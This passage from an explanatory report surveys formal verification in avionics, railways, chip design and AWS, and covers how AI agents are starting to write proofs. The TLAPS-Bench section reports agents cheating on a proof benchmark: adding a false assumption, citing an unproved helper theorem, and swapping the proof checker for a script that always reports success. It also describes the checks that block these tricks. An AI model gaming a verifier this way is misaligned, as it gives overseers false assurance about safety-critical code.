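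A third document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the evidence a regulator demands before a tool's output may replace a human check. How much evidence is needed depends on the damage a faulty tool could do. A code generator whose output nobody checks could put an error into the aircraft, so for level A software its makers have to develop it about as carefully as the flight software. A verification tool can only miss an error, so the demands on it are much lower. A tool needs no qualification if people or a qualified tool verify everything it produces.

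### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus was using formal verification before DO-333 was published. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that it had been building formal verification into its avionics software development since 2001. On software for the A380, it replaced some unit tests with "unit proofs". For each C function, an engineer wrote the low-level requirement as logical conditions on the inputs and outputs. A prover called Caveat then tried to show that the function always met them. People work with Dafny in a similar way, but at Airbus the conditions also served as certification documents that the developers had to write anyway.

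Airbus also uses static analysis. Astrée, an analyser from the École normale supérieure in Paris, looks for errors such as division by zero and access outside an array. Unlike many bug-finding tools, it is sound, meaning that if it reports no possible errors of these kinds, there are none. Its developers report that in 2003 it proved the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, free of such errors in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Another tool, aiT, calculates an upper limit on how long a piece of code can take to run on a given processor.

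CompCert, the C compiler verified in Rocq, has been proved to produce machine-level programs that behave only in ways the C source allows. Without such a guarantee, makers of level A software often switch off the compiler's optimizations so that engineers can match the machine code to the source line by line. This makes the code run more slowly. Airbus engineers evaluated CompCert with its creator, Xavier Leroy, and found that flight-control code had shorter worst-case running times than with their usual unoptimized compilation, so speed was part of the appeal. The proof is also a one-off investment that benefits every program compiled with CompCert.

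The clearest statement on cost is in *Testing or Formal Verification*, a 2013 article by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues from Airbus, Dassault and AdaCore, the company behind SPARK. It reports that replacing tests with formal verification has been cost-effective for both aircraft makers because it made maintenance easier and saved time on repeated work. All three companies had an interest in that conclusion, but the aircraft makers were paying for the work and could have gone back to testing.

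The savings in maintenance are surprising, because maintaining proofs causes other users so much trouble. Two differences may explain them. First, each unit proof covers one function, so a change usually affects few proofs, whereas a change to seL4 can break an invariant of the whole kernel. Second, the tests that proofs replaced were also expensive to maintain. After each change, an aircraft maker has to revise the affected tests, rerun them and document the results for the authorities. A web company that skips most of this work would not save as much.

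### Would AI-written proofs change this?

On a plain reading of DO-330, a regulator could accept an AI-written proof today. If a qualified checker verifies the proof, the model that wrote it needs no qualification. The company would still have to convince the regulator that the method is sound and suits the purpose, as it would for a human-written proof.

Railways already have a certified proof tool. European rail standards group software tools into three classes. T2 covers tools that verify or test software and could miss a defect but not create one, and T3 covers tools whose output ends up in the program. CLEARSY's *T2 certification for Atelier B* (2025) reports that the certification body CERTIFER certified Atelier B in January 2025 as a T2 tool for SIL 4, the strictest safety level. The certificate covers proofs about both software and whole systems. CLEARSY's *A world first* (2025) describes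 the system proofs, in which engineers show that a system is safe if each of its components meets certain requirements.

An AI system could write the proof scripts for such a tool without weakening the guarantee. But new proof rules would enlarge the trusted base, and a model that could add them freely might "prove" anything. Somebody would have to validate each rule, as the Roissy team did with its 290. A small proof checker would reduce this risk. *BARReL* (2026) connects Atelier B to Lean, which has such a checker, but a rail supplier would then need evidence that both Lean and the connection can be trusted.

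Free proofs would probably matter more for aircraft than for driverless trains. Rail suppliers that use the B method have already automated most of their proving, while aircraft makers still have many unit tests that proofs could replace. Replacing those tests would save money, but it would require formal low-level requirements. If a company writes its requirements in English, an AI system can draft the formal version, and an engineer would then have to check that it means the same thing. DO-333 also requires a check that the requirements are complete, which depends on what the aircraft needs.

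Much of the remaining work lies outside the proof. Engineers need an accurate model of the processor to bound the running time, and modern processors are hard to model. Hardware can fail even if the software is perfect. Integration tests check whether the sensors, network and software work together. Traceability links every requirement to its code and evidence. An AI system could draft many of those links, but a proof checker would not catch the wrong ones.

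Verified software can also be unsafe if its specification is flawed. Alstom had used B to develop the software for its Urbalis 400 zone controller, which keeps trains apart. The proofs showed that the code met its specification, but not that the algorithm in the specification kept the trains safe. Ter Beek and colleagues describe how CLEARSY, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf later built separate models that relate the trains' actual positions to the zones the software calculates. CLEARSY did similar work for two lines in New York, and the second took half the effort because CLEARSY could reuse models from the first.

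Wrong data can also make a correct program unsafe. In December 2019 a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed a set of points at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100, while the signalling system displayed a maximum of 170. French accident investigators traced the wrong display to an error in the data describing the line, which the checks had missed. A proof of the train's software would have assumed that the data was correct.

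### What rail bodies and suppliers say about AI

In April 2026 CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, its standard for railway software. The draft, *Railway Applications* (2026), is the most direct official text on AI in certified rail development. It contains guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, and adds no new technical requirements. The comment period ran until 26 June, and CENELEC plans to publish the final version in April 2027.

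The draft distinguishes AI that runs on the train from AI that helps people write software. It is cautious about the first because a trained model learns its behaviour from data, so engineers cannot trace requirements to its parts, and test coverage is hard to demonstrate. It allows the second in tools of any class, including T3, and says that the standard's table of software architecture techniques, which includes an entry on AI, does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. It lists generating code from a written specification as an example of what generative AI does. CENELEC attributes the less strict treatment of these tools to the early state of AI standards for safety-critical railways, which leaves little for a stricter rule to refer to.

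The parent standard, EN 50716, may do more to increase demand for proofs. According to ter Beek and colleagues, it strongly recommends formal proof at all four safety levels, whereas its predecessor did so mainly at the top two. If Lecomte and colleagues are right that companies adopt formal methods when a standard calls for them, many rail suppliers now have a reason to look for cheaper proofs. AI could help provide them, which would matter for less critical software because it has smaller budgets and fewer specialists.

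CLEARSY is already experimenting with AI. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) plans a role for language models in checking European train-control data, and lists other company projects that include AI help with writing specifications and with B proof tactics. Lecomte, who works at CLEARSY, also co-wrote the railway history, which proposes that language models draft requirements, suggest invariants and explain failed proofs. Formal tools would determine what to accept. The models would stay outside the safety-critical scope, so they wouldn't need to be certified. Testing, hazard analysis and outside audits would continue as before, and the supplier that signs the safety case would remain responsible for the product.

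This arrangement would also ease a concern in CENELEC's draft, which warns that cloud-based tools change over time, so a supplier may be unable to reproduce its results years later. The draft recommends recording versions and keeping local copies. A train can stay in service for decades, far longer than any language model is likely to remain available. Losing the model hardly matters for a proof, because the supplier can store the proof and run the checker again. Requirements drafted by a model have no such checker, so the supplier would have to keep a record of who reviewed them and why they were accepted.

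## Computer chips: the industry where verification is routine

Makers of ordinary processors adopted formal verification because a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive to correct, not because a regulator required it. A software company can send its customers a new version overnight, but a chip company has to correct the design, pay for new masks (the stencils that print the circuit) and wait months for the factory, a cycle called a respin. If the chips are already on sale, the company may also have to replace them.

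### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. The Pentium divided step by step, as in long division, and looked up each digit of the answer in a table. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. As a result, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so random testing was unlikely to find it.

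Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After weeks of protest, it offered them to everyone and charged $475 million against its 1994 earnings. According to *Chips with Confidence*, a set of slides on the history of this work, Intel set up a formal verification research group in early 1995. The group could build on academic research into suitable methods, which Intel had helped fund since 1990.

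### How engineers check a circuit

A digital circuit consists of logic gates and flip-flops, which are one-bit memories that change only when a clock ticks. Suppose two processor cores share a memory, and a small circuit controls which of them may use it. Each core sends the circuit a request signal (r1 or r2) and receives a grant signal (g1 or g2).

```
at each clock tick, simultaneously:
    g1 := r1 and not g2
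    g2 := r2 and not g1

property: g1 and g2 are never both true
```

An engineer writes the property, and a tool turns the circuit and the property into one logical formula. A solver then looks for values of the four signals that would make both grants true after the next tick. Here it finds that if neither core has a grant and both ask at once, both get one. The engineer can repair the circuit by giving core 1 priority, changing the second line to "r2 and not g1 and not r1". A double grant would now require r1 to be both true and false, so the solver finds no violation, and the property holds after every tick.

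Most properties are harder to verify because they hold only in states the circuit can reach. Tools often write out the circuit's behaviour for a fixed number of clock ticks and search it for a violation. Proving that the property holds at all later ticks requires an invariant, like the hint in the square-root example.

Intel verifies arithmetic mainly by symbolic simulation, which feeds variables into the circuit instead of the zeros and ones an ordinary simulator uses. Each wire then carries a formula, and a tool compares the formula at the output with the specification. One run can cover every input, which for an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers means 2^160 combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^48.

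Proofs about circuits are easier to automate than most proofs about software because a circuit has a fixed number of wires and a typical instruction finishes after a known number of clock cycles. The whole computation therefore fits into one finite formula. A program may repeat a loop an unknown number of times and build lists of any length, so a person usually has to supply invariants. Circuits lose much of this advantage when their parts feed results back to one another. Formulas can also grow too large for the tool, and then a person has to split the problem.

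### Intel replaces testing with proofs

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel verified the part of the processor that carries out calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks a program's instructions. Intel normally tested such a component by listing interesting scenarios and running random inputs until nearly all of them had occurred. For the Core i7's execution engine, it replaced this kind of testing entirely with formal verification. It still used some simulation for the early design and continued to simulate the whole chip.

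Intel's proofs took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at any one time. The seL4 proof took about as much effort, but Intel's proofs replaced testing that would otherwise have required a team of about the same size, or slightly smaller. Even the full cost of the proofs was small compared with the Pentium charge. At the $139,000 per person-year implied by the seL4 accounts, 20 person-years would cost less than $3 million, although Intel's engineers may well have cost more.

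Much of the effort went into writing specifications, because Intel's manuals describe the instructions that programmers see, but many internal microinstructions had no precise documentation. Symbolic simulation could then verify most microinstructions directly. Division, the operation that had failed in the Pentium, was among the exceptions and needed a proof in stages. For the control logic, people had to write an invariant with about 800 parts. It was long partly because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in areas it isn't using, and the proof had to cover every combination of running and stopped areas.

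Three bugs reached manufactured chips, the fewest for any major component of the processor. Simulation of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues trace three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to proofs that the team had not finished in time. In one case the engine correctly followed a protocol for talking to the memory system, but the protocol was wrong. Kaivola and colleagues were reporting on their own project, but they described in detail the bugs it missed.

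Intel's verification team explains why formal verification often looks like a poor investment. If a company adds proofs to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the bugs first and get the credit. Proving only part of a component saves little testing, because engineers still run random tests on all of it to look for problems they haven't thought of. The large saving comes from replacing the tests for a whole component, but then the proofs have to cover everything the tests covered and keep up with a design that changes every day. The team managed this partly because it could reuse methods and code from earlier processors. It reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week.

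### What the industry surveys show

The best figures on the wider industry come from a survey that Siemens EDA runs every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if chip makers believe verification is a growing problem for them. It writes the questions and analyses the answers, though it says it leaves its customer list out of the sample.

| Chip projects | Earlier survey | Latest available figure |
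|---|---|---|
| Use formal property checking | about 27% (2012) | 35% (2022) |
| Average share of project time spent on verification | 57% (2014) | roughly half (2026, including reprogrammable chips) |
| Verification engineers per design engineer | 0.6 (2007) | about 1 (2022) |
| Work at first manufacture | 32% (2020) | 5% (2026) |

The share of chip projects using property checking grew early and then levelled off. Siemens EDA's *Part 11* implies 27% for 2012. SemiWiki, a trade site, reported nearly 35% for 2016, and its *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives 35% for 2022. Use is significantly higher on designs with more than 10 million gates, according to Siemens EDA's *Part 9*. These figures exclude equivalence checking, which proves that two versions of a circuit behave alike, and projects that use only ready-made checks, such as those for deadlock, where parts of the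 chip wait for each other forever. SemiWiki attributes about half of reported formal use to such ready-made checks, which need little expertise. Property checking in the full sense is therefore routine at companies like Intel but not in most chip projects.

Chip makers nevertheless spend heavily on verification of all kinds. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) reports an average peak of 11.4 verification engineers and 10.3 design engineers per project, and the designers spent 47% of their own time on verification. For processors, five verification engineers per designer is not unusual. A company with this many people already doing verification can staff proof work by moving some of them from testing.

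Few chips work the first time they are manufactured, and the share that do has fallen sharply. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports a share of 30 to 33% in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, except for 26% in 2018. Later surveys found 24% in 2022, 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026. The long-term trend is uncertain because the survey changed how it recruited participants starting in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). That change can't explain the drop between 2024 and 2026.

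Chips also need respins because of problems with analogue circuits, power consumption or manufacturing yield, which proofs about logic don't address, so the decline in first-silicon success doesn't show that proofs have stopped working. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points to more software, security requirements and interaction between parts as possible reasons, but warns that the survey cannot establish a cause. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline to 2024 was especially steep among companies, such as carmakers and cloud providers, that used to buy chips and now design their own. Less experienced teams may account for part of the decline at these companies.

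### What AI changes in 2026

In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 respondents report using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimization methods as well as language models. The leading uses are finding the causes of failures, generating tests and analysing test coverage. All of these help with testing, so the survey is weak evidence that AI is making proofs more common.

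Jason Hickey went much further in a project he describes in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026). Hickey designed network switches in the 1980s and later built a proof assistant. Over five weeks in summer 2026, he directed Claude agents that produced a verified compiler, a chip design and a large body of mathematics in Lean. The chip design includes a switch based on a theorem about self-routing networks that Hickey published in 1990. The agents proved in Lean that the switch's routing schedule is correct. Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many people's small designs together. The chip does not exist yet and is expected in May 2027.

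Lean checked only part of the path from theorem to chip. In the version Hickey first submitted, 288 of 902 flip-flops came from circuit descriptions generated from Lean. In the final version, such descriptions account for 12.9% of the logic cells, all in units that multiply and add or that send data out bit by bit. The agents wrote the switch and a small processor core directly in a hardware language. Other tools used solvers to check that the Lean-generated parts were translated correctly into gates.

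Hickey spent about 37 hours on the project during the five days for which he measured his time. He gives no cost in dollars, and he withdrew an estimate of how much verification added to the cost because repeated measurements differed by a factor of 52. The project shows that one expert can now produce such a design quickly, but not how the cost compares with ordinary testing.

Commercial AI provers are also moving into hardware. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions in passing that Harmonic, which makes the prover Aristotle, verifies hardware designs as well as C programs.

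### Do specialists still write the properties?

Nobody has to write properties for ready-made checks, because the tool derives them from the circuit. For everything else, chip makers still depend on people who can write them. Synopsys' *Bridging the Gap* (2025), from another large seller of verification tools, lists the need for "strong expertise in formal methods, assertion writing, and tool usage" among the obstacles to adoption. An assertion is a property written in the hardware language.

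In Hickey's project, the agents wrote both the formal specifications and the proofs. Hickey described the goal in English and answered questions about gaps and contradictions in it. He never reviewed a proof, but read a simplified version of each specification, which Lean had proved to follow from the full one. The simplified version can therefore leave out part of what the agents proved but cannot overstate it. This method still requires someone who can judge whether a formal statement is the right one, and Hickey has decades of practice.

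AI will probably replace some of the specialist's skills sooner than others. Intel's team described finding invariants as one of the two hardest parts of the work and "something of a black art". A language model can guess at invariants safely, because the tool rejects any that don't hold. Guessing at properties is less safe, because a circuit can satisfy its property and still be faulty. The solver would report success on the repaired memory circuit above, but a designer would see at once that core 2 never gets the memory if core 1 never stops asking. The remaining work may therefore suit experts on the chip better than experts on the proof tools.

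Assumptions also need checking. Intel's team automatically turned its assumptions about the surrounding circuits into checks that ran whenever colleagues simulated the whole chip. The checks exposed many wrong assumptions, and they would work just as well for assumptions an AI system wrote.

### What carries over to software

Software teams can copy several of these practices. They can turn assumptions into run-time checks and start with properties that need no specification from the user, such as the absence of crashes. They can also choose components with clear boundaries and replace those components' tests with proofs, as Airbus did with its unit tests.

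But testing is a stronger alternative to proof in software than in chips. Before the Core i7 existed, engineers could simulate the whole chip at only two or three clock ticks per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation on a large server farm added up to no more than a few minutes of the real chip's running time. A programmer can run the program itself at full speed from the first day, so formal verification has to catch bugs that far more testing has missed.

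Software also lacks the fixed size that makes circuits easy to verify automatically. AI reduces this disadvantage because a model can propose the invariants that a software proof needs. But AI doesn't change who loses money when a bug gets through. Intel had to pay for replacement processors, whereas most software companies only have to send out a patch.

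## Amazon Web Services: choosing which components to verify

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing power. It runs most of the software behind those services on its own machines, so it can patch that software quickly, but a serious bug may lose or expose customers' data before AWS fixes it. No law requires AWS to prove its code correct, but since 2011 its engineers have used formal methods of very different strengths, from checks on a design to machine-checked proofs about running code.

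### Checking a design before writing the code

TLA+ is a language for describing a system's design in simple mathematics. An engineer writes down the states the system can be in, the steps that can happen next (including crashes and lost messages) and the properties that must always hold. A model checker then tries every order of steps in a small version of the system.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that AWS had used TLA+ on ten large systems by 2015. One was DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data to several data centres. The engineer who had designed the copying mechanism learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and heavy testing had all missed. Triggering it took at least 35 steps. Another engineer modelled an algorithm with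 a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The checker found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed did not work.

The engineers who built the systems wrote many of these models, and most needed two to three weeks to get useful results. The promoters of TLA+ inside the company avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". These early users may have been unusually keen, since some taught themselves on evenings and weekends. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ when AWS extended the method to more teams. Since 2019 AWS has therefore developed P, a language in which a design looks like a group of programs sending each other messages. TLA+ also remained in use, and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) counts dozens of projects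 over more than ten years.

When colleagues asked how they could know that the code followed the design, Newcombe and his coauthors answered, "we do not know". In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which compares the logs of a running system with its P model. This can only reveal violations that have already happened. A TLA+ model also doesn't predict overload, for example when slow servers cause customers' programs to retry, which slows the servers further.

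Some smaller companies also report savings from design models. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites eSpark Learning, where engineers spent two days modelling a service migration in TLA+. They found serious bugs and estimated that the work saved about $100,000 a year in maintenance.

### Weaker checks that ordinary engineers can maintain

ShardStore, a program of about 44,000 lines of Rust, writes customers' data to disk in S3, Amazon's storage service. Its developers change it constantly. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) judged full verification impractical for a system of that size and complexity. They instead used lightweight formal methods, which check code against a precise specification without proving that it always complies.

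Their specifications are reference models, small programs that do the same job as the real one in the simplest possible way. For example, ShardStore keeps its index in a complicated structure spread across the disk, while the reference model uses an ordinary in-memory table. In simplified form, the check works like this:

```
start with an empty store and an empty table
repeat many times:
    pick a random operation (put, get, delete, ...)
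    run it on both the store and the table
    report an error if they no longer hold the same data
```

The model also defines which recent writes the store may lose in a crash. Other tools test concurrent tasks by running their steps in different orders. One of these tools found a timing bug. A task had written new index data to disk, but before it recorded the location, a clean-up task scanned the same area and discarded the data because nothing pointed to it. The first task then recorded a location that no longer held the data, so recent index entries were lost. The developers fixed this by making the first task lock the area until it had recorded the location.

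The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers, including two mistakes in a reference model. Two specialists worked on the checks full-time for nine months and a third specialist for three months, or 1.75 person-years in total. The seL4 team spent about 11 person-years on its proofs, excluding work on general tools, for a fifth as much code as ShardStore has. The models and checks together are about 20% of the size of ShardStore's code, whereas fully verified storage systems need three to ten times as many lines of proof as of code.

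The specialists first wrote their models in modelling languages they knew. They switched to Rust after discussing the models' long-term maintenance with the ShardStore engineers. The engineers also use the models as stand-ins for real components in their unit tests, so they have to keep the models up to date. By 2021, engineers with no background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the checks.

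In return, the team accepted that random checks can miss bugs. In one case, every test used such a large cache that the code for handling data missing from the cache hardly ever ran. A reviewer found a bug in that code by reading it. S3 can tolerate some such failures because it keeps copies of data on several machines. A faulty recovery on one machine does not lose customers' data, but it does create a lot of repair traffic, which AWS pays for.

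### Access policies and the Cedar language

An access policy states who may do what with which data. Suppose a company merges several rules into one and wants to be sure nobody's permissions have changed. Tests could try only some of the possible requests, but a solver can search for any request that one version allows and the other refuses. If none exists, the two versions are equivalent. The policies are already precise, so nobody has to write a separate model of them.

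AWS designed the policy language Cedar so that tools can translate policies exactly into logic and answer questions about them, according to *Cedar*, a paper about the language. A mistake in the program that applies the policies could still let the wrong person in. Cedar's developers therefore wrote a simple model of that program, first in Dafny and later in Lean, and proved safety and security properties of the model. They wrote the production version separately in Rust and run millions of random tests to compare it with the model. The proofs cover only the model, so the evidence that the Rust code behaves the same way comes from the tests.

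### Cryptography that became faster

RSA, a method of encryption and digital signatures, suits formal verification because its specification is a short piece of arithmetic that has hardly changed in decades. Fast RSA code is much harder to understand than the arithmetic, especially when programmers tune it for a specific processor. Before AWS used proofs, reviewers often needed months to become confident in such optimizations.

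Specialists in AWS's automated reasoning group optimized RSA for Amazon's Graviton2 processor and proved the new code correct in the proof assistant HOL Light. According to *Software is infrastructure*, the processor could then handle 33% to 94% more signatures in the same time, depending on key size. Because AWS's machines spend a large share of their time on cryptography, the faster code lets AWS do the same work with fewer machines.

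### The rewritten authorization engine

AWS's authorization engine checks every request to more than 200 services against customers' access policies, over a billion times a second. By 2019 the team found it increasingly hard to change the engine without fear of breaking something for existing customers. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how they replaced it with a verified version over four years.

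The team first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the tools for Java could not handle it. They rewrote the engine in Dafny and built a compiler that turns Dafny into readable Java, so that the engineers who ran the old engine could review the new one without learning Dafny. The program has 2,751 lines, with 11,570 lines of specification and proof. The team, which included Dafny's creator, Rustan Leino, proved that the program follows the specification. They also proved 52 facts about the specification itself, such as that a rule denying a request always overrides one allowing it.

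The specification had to describe what the old engine did, including behaviour nobody had written down. Random tests against the old engine exposed 13 differences in an early version. The team then ran the new engine beside the old one on real requests and found seven more, all of them errors or gaps in the specification. For example, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates because it thought they could not affect a decision, but occasionally they did. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests before AWS switched to it in early 2024.

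Writing the specification, the program and the proofs took about a third of the effort. The compiler took another third, and testing took the rest. Eliminating the proof effort would therefore have saved less than a third of the work, much as at Roissy, where proof took 27%.

Proof maintenance was also a problem. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed some releases by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs more stable by spelling out more steps for the solver. In the module that handles text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100.

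The new engine responded 65% faster on average. *An unexpected discovery*, an AWS blog post by Byron Cook, who founded the company's automated reasoning group, gives 50%. Some of the gain may have come from rewriting old code. But the team also optimized the engine further during the trial, proved each optimization correct, and never saw one change a decision.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS runs virtual machines belonging to different customers on the same computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart, and a bug in it could let one customer read another's data. AWS's existing hypervisor also managed devices and business rules, which made it too complex to verify easily. Engineers moved isolation into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor must now send this component a request before it can access a customer's virtual machine.

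The engineers designed the component to be verified from the start and wrote it in a restricted form of Rust. They also used lighter tools on it, such as random testing and the model checker Kani (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). Specialists wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle, and the team included its creator, Lawrence Paulson. The proofs and models grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 at the general release in June 2026. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* compares them in scale to those for seL4, but does not report how many person-years the work took or how many bugs it found.

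To prove confidentiality, the team compares two possible states of the computer that look the same to an observer but differ in another customer's private data. The two states must still look the same after any step, because the observer could learn something about the private data from any visible difference. The team also proved that one customer's machine cannot alter another's private data, and that the verified code follows its specification without crashing or misusing memory.

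Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proofs, report that the proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines but not yet the handling of attached devices or all of the code for interrupts and faults. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. They are therefore narrower than InfoQ (2026) suggested when it described the release as bringing "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines". AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

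### Why the proofs pay for themselves

People usually justify verification by the losses it prevents, which are hard to measure because the failures never happened. In the AWS post, Cook argues instead that verified code is often faster and easier to change than the code it replaces. Fixing bugs sometimes makes the code faster, and engineers attempt bolder optimizations when a tool can check the result. After AWS modelled S3's index, it could ship improvements every one to two months instead of about once a quarter. Models in P and TLA+ also helped engineers cut the round trips needed to commit a transaction in the Aurora database from two to one and a half.

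The proof saves time and reduces risk, but it does not make the code faster. A team could write the same RSA code without a proof and spend months reviewing it. None of these accounts compares a project with a similar one that did not use formal methods.

AWS is also unusually well placed to profit from faster code, because it pays for the computers that run it. If a company's programs run on its customers' machines, most of the saving would go to the customers. Few companies also have any code that runs a billion times a second.

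Those savings do not justify a full proof for everything. Brooker and Desai reserve proofs mainly for critical security boundaries, such as authorization and the separation of virtual machines. When AWS introduced the ShardStore work, it explained that S3 gets lighter checks because its specifications are large, require experts to write, and would have to keep up with services that change every day. For these services, a weaker check that engineers keep running is more useful than a proof that soon goes out of date.

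Nearly all of this evidence comes from Amazon's own staff. The company uses its proofs to attract security-conscious customers, so it has a reason to publicize successes. The papers report delays and missed bugs within successful projects, but companies seldom write about proofs they abandoned. So the papers are better evidence that verification can be worthwhile at AWS than of how often it is.

### What AI has changed at AWS

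Amazon has published more expectations than measurements about AI and verification. Brooker and Desai say the main barriers are the steep learning curve and the need for specialists, and they expect AI assistants to help developers write models and specifications soon. That help could matter more at AWS than faster proving, since most of its teams use design models and lightweight checks that need no proofs. Neither Saidi nor Amazon Science mentions AI when describing how the Nitro proofs came about.

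*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) is an October interview with Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and is now a vice president at AWS. It covers how AI is making formal verification more accessible and why AI-written software needs it. De Moura points out that users can export a Lean proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. This makes it safer to accept proofs from an AI system.

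### Can AI prove the designs correct?

Model checkers usually examine small versions of a design, with perhaps three servers and a few messages. A proof can cover any number of servers and messages, but engineers rarely wrote one for a TLA+ design because it took so much work. In November 2026, *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues) tested whether AI agents could write these proofs. The team includes Chris Newcombe, who introduced TLA+ at Amazon and now works at Oracle.

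The agents received a design and a property, and had to find the invariants and write the whole proof themselves. They could use model checkers to test their ideas. The test covered 70 properties of 12 designs. A property counted as proved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The costs below include all attempts.

| Model and effort setting | Properties proved, of 70 | Total model cost | Cost per proved property |
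|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 31 | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 25 | $98 | $4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 30 | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 15 | $5,602 | $373 |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum | 7 | $31 | $4 |

At these prices, a company could try to prove every design it has already modelled. The success rates probably understate what AI can do with typical designs, because Cheng and colleagues remove tasks from the test once they become too easy. They also tested only OpenAI's models.

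The results varied greatly between designs. Sol and Astra proved all 15 properties of a protocol that keeps processors' copies of memory consistent. For etcd, a widely used data store, Sol proved that two servers can never lead at the same time in the same term. It did not prove that the system keeps every entry it has committed, which matters most to people who store data in it.

Two of the failures are directly relevant to Amazon. One involved a design from Amazon that lets database transactions run at the same time while giving the same results as if they ran one after another. Astra tried a promising approach, which was to give each transaction a number that increases along every dependency so that dependencies can't form a circle. It proved the supporting facts but left the hardest part to the automatic solver without breaking it into smaller steps, and the solver failed. The other was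 Wildfire, a shared-memory protocol that no model proved and that Newcombe and colleagues had called similar in size and complexity to some of Amazon's larger specifications.

Some agents also tried to cheat. One added a false assumption, which lets anything be proved. Another relied on a helper theorem whose proof it had left out, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The test system blocks these tricks by making the design read-only, tracing every theorem a proof depends on, and checking the result again on a clean copy of the tools. A company that used AI provers without such safeguards could pay for worthless proofs.

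The work also uncovered 46 problems in the specifications. In a design from the database company MongoDB, an agent found that one transaction could read data from two points in time if it passed through two routers. The earlier model checking had used only one router, so it could not have found the error. Proofs that take little effort to produce could help Amazon find similar gaps in its own design models.

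## The xv6 kernel: two researchers and AI agents in 102 days

The agents in the TLA+ test proved properties of designs, which leave out most of a program's details. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a proof about the machine code of a working operating-system kernel. The two MIT researchers directed AI agents that wrote the whole proof in the summer of 2026. The kernel, xv6, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, somewhat fewer than seL4, whose proof took about 20 person-years.

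Universities use xv6 to teach students how an operating system works. It imitates an early version of Unix and keeps its file system and device drivers inside the kernel, whereas seL4 leaves both to ordinary programs. The xv6 kernel also runs on several processor cores at once, and an interrupt can arrive while it is working. Earlier researchers often changed a kernel to suit their tools. Bornholt, Torlak, Wang and their colleagues, for example, based Hyperkernel's interface on xv6 but ruled out unbounded loops so that a solver could do most of the proving. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in xv6 beyond fixing bugs and removing some debugging aids for students.

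### What the proof covers

The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk contents, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In one place, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, and the agents had to prove that this gives the same answer. The proof uses the official formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of memory, devices and power failures.

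They proved safety, meaning that the kernel never does certain bad things. Programs cannot corrupt the kernel, and the file system stays consistent even if the power fails during a write. They did not prove progress, so a kernel that hung forever could still satisfy the theorem. They also did not prove secrecy between processes, which seL4's confidentiality proof covers. The theorem also does not apply to every RISC-V chip, because some may reorder memory operations more freely than the model allows.

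Several cores sharing memory make such a proof hard. Suppose two cores run this code:

```
acquire(lock)
count = count + 1
release(lock)
```

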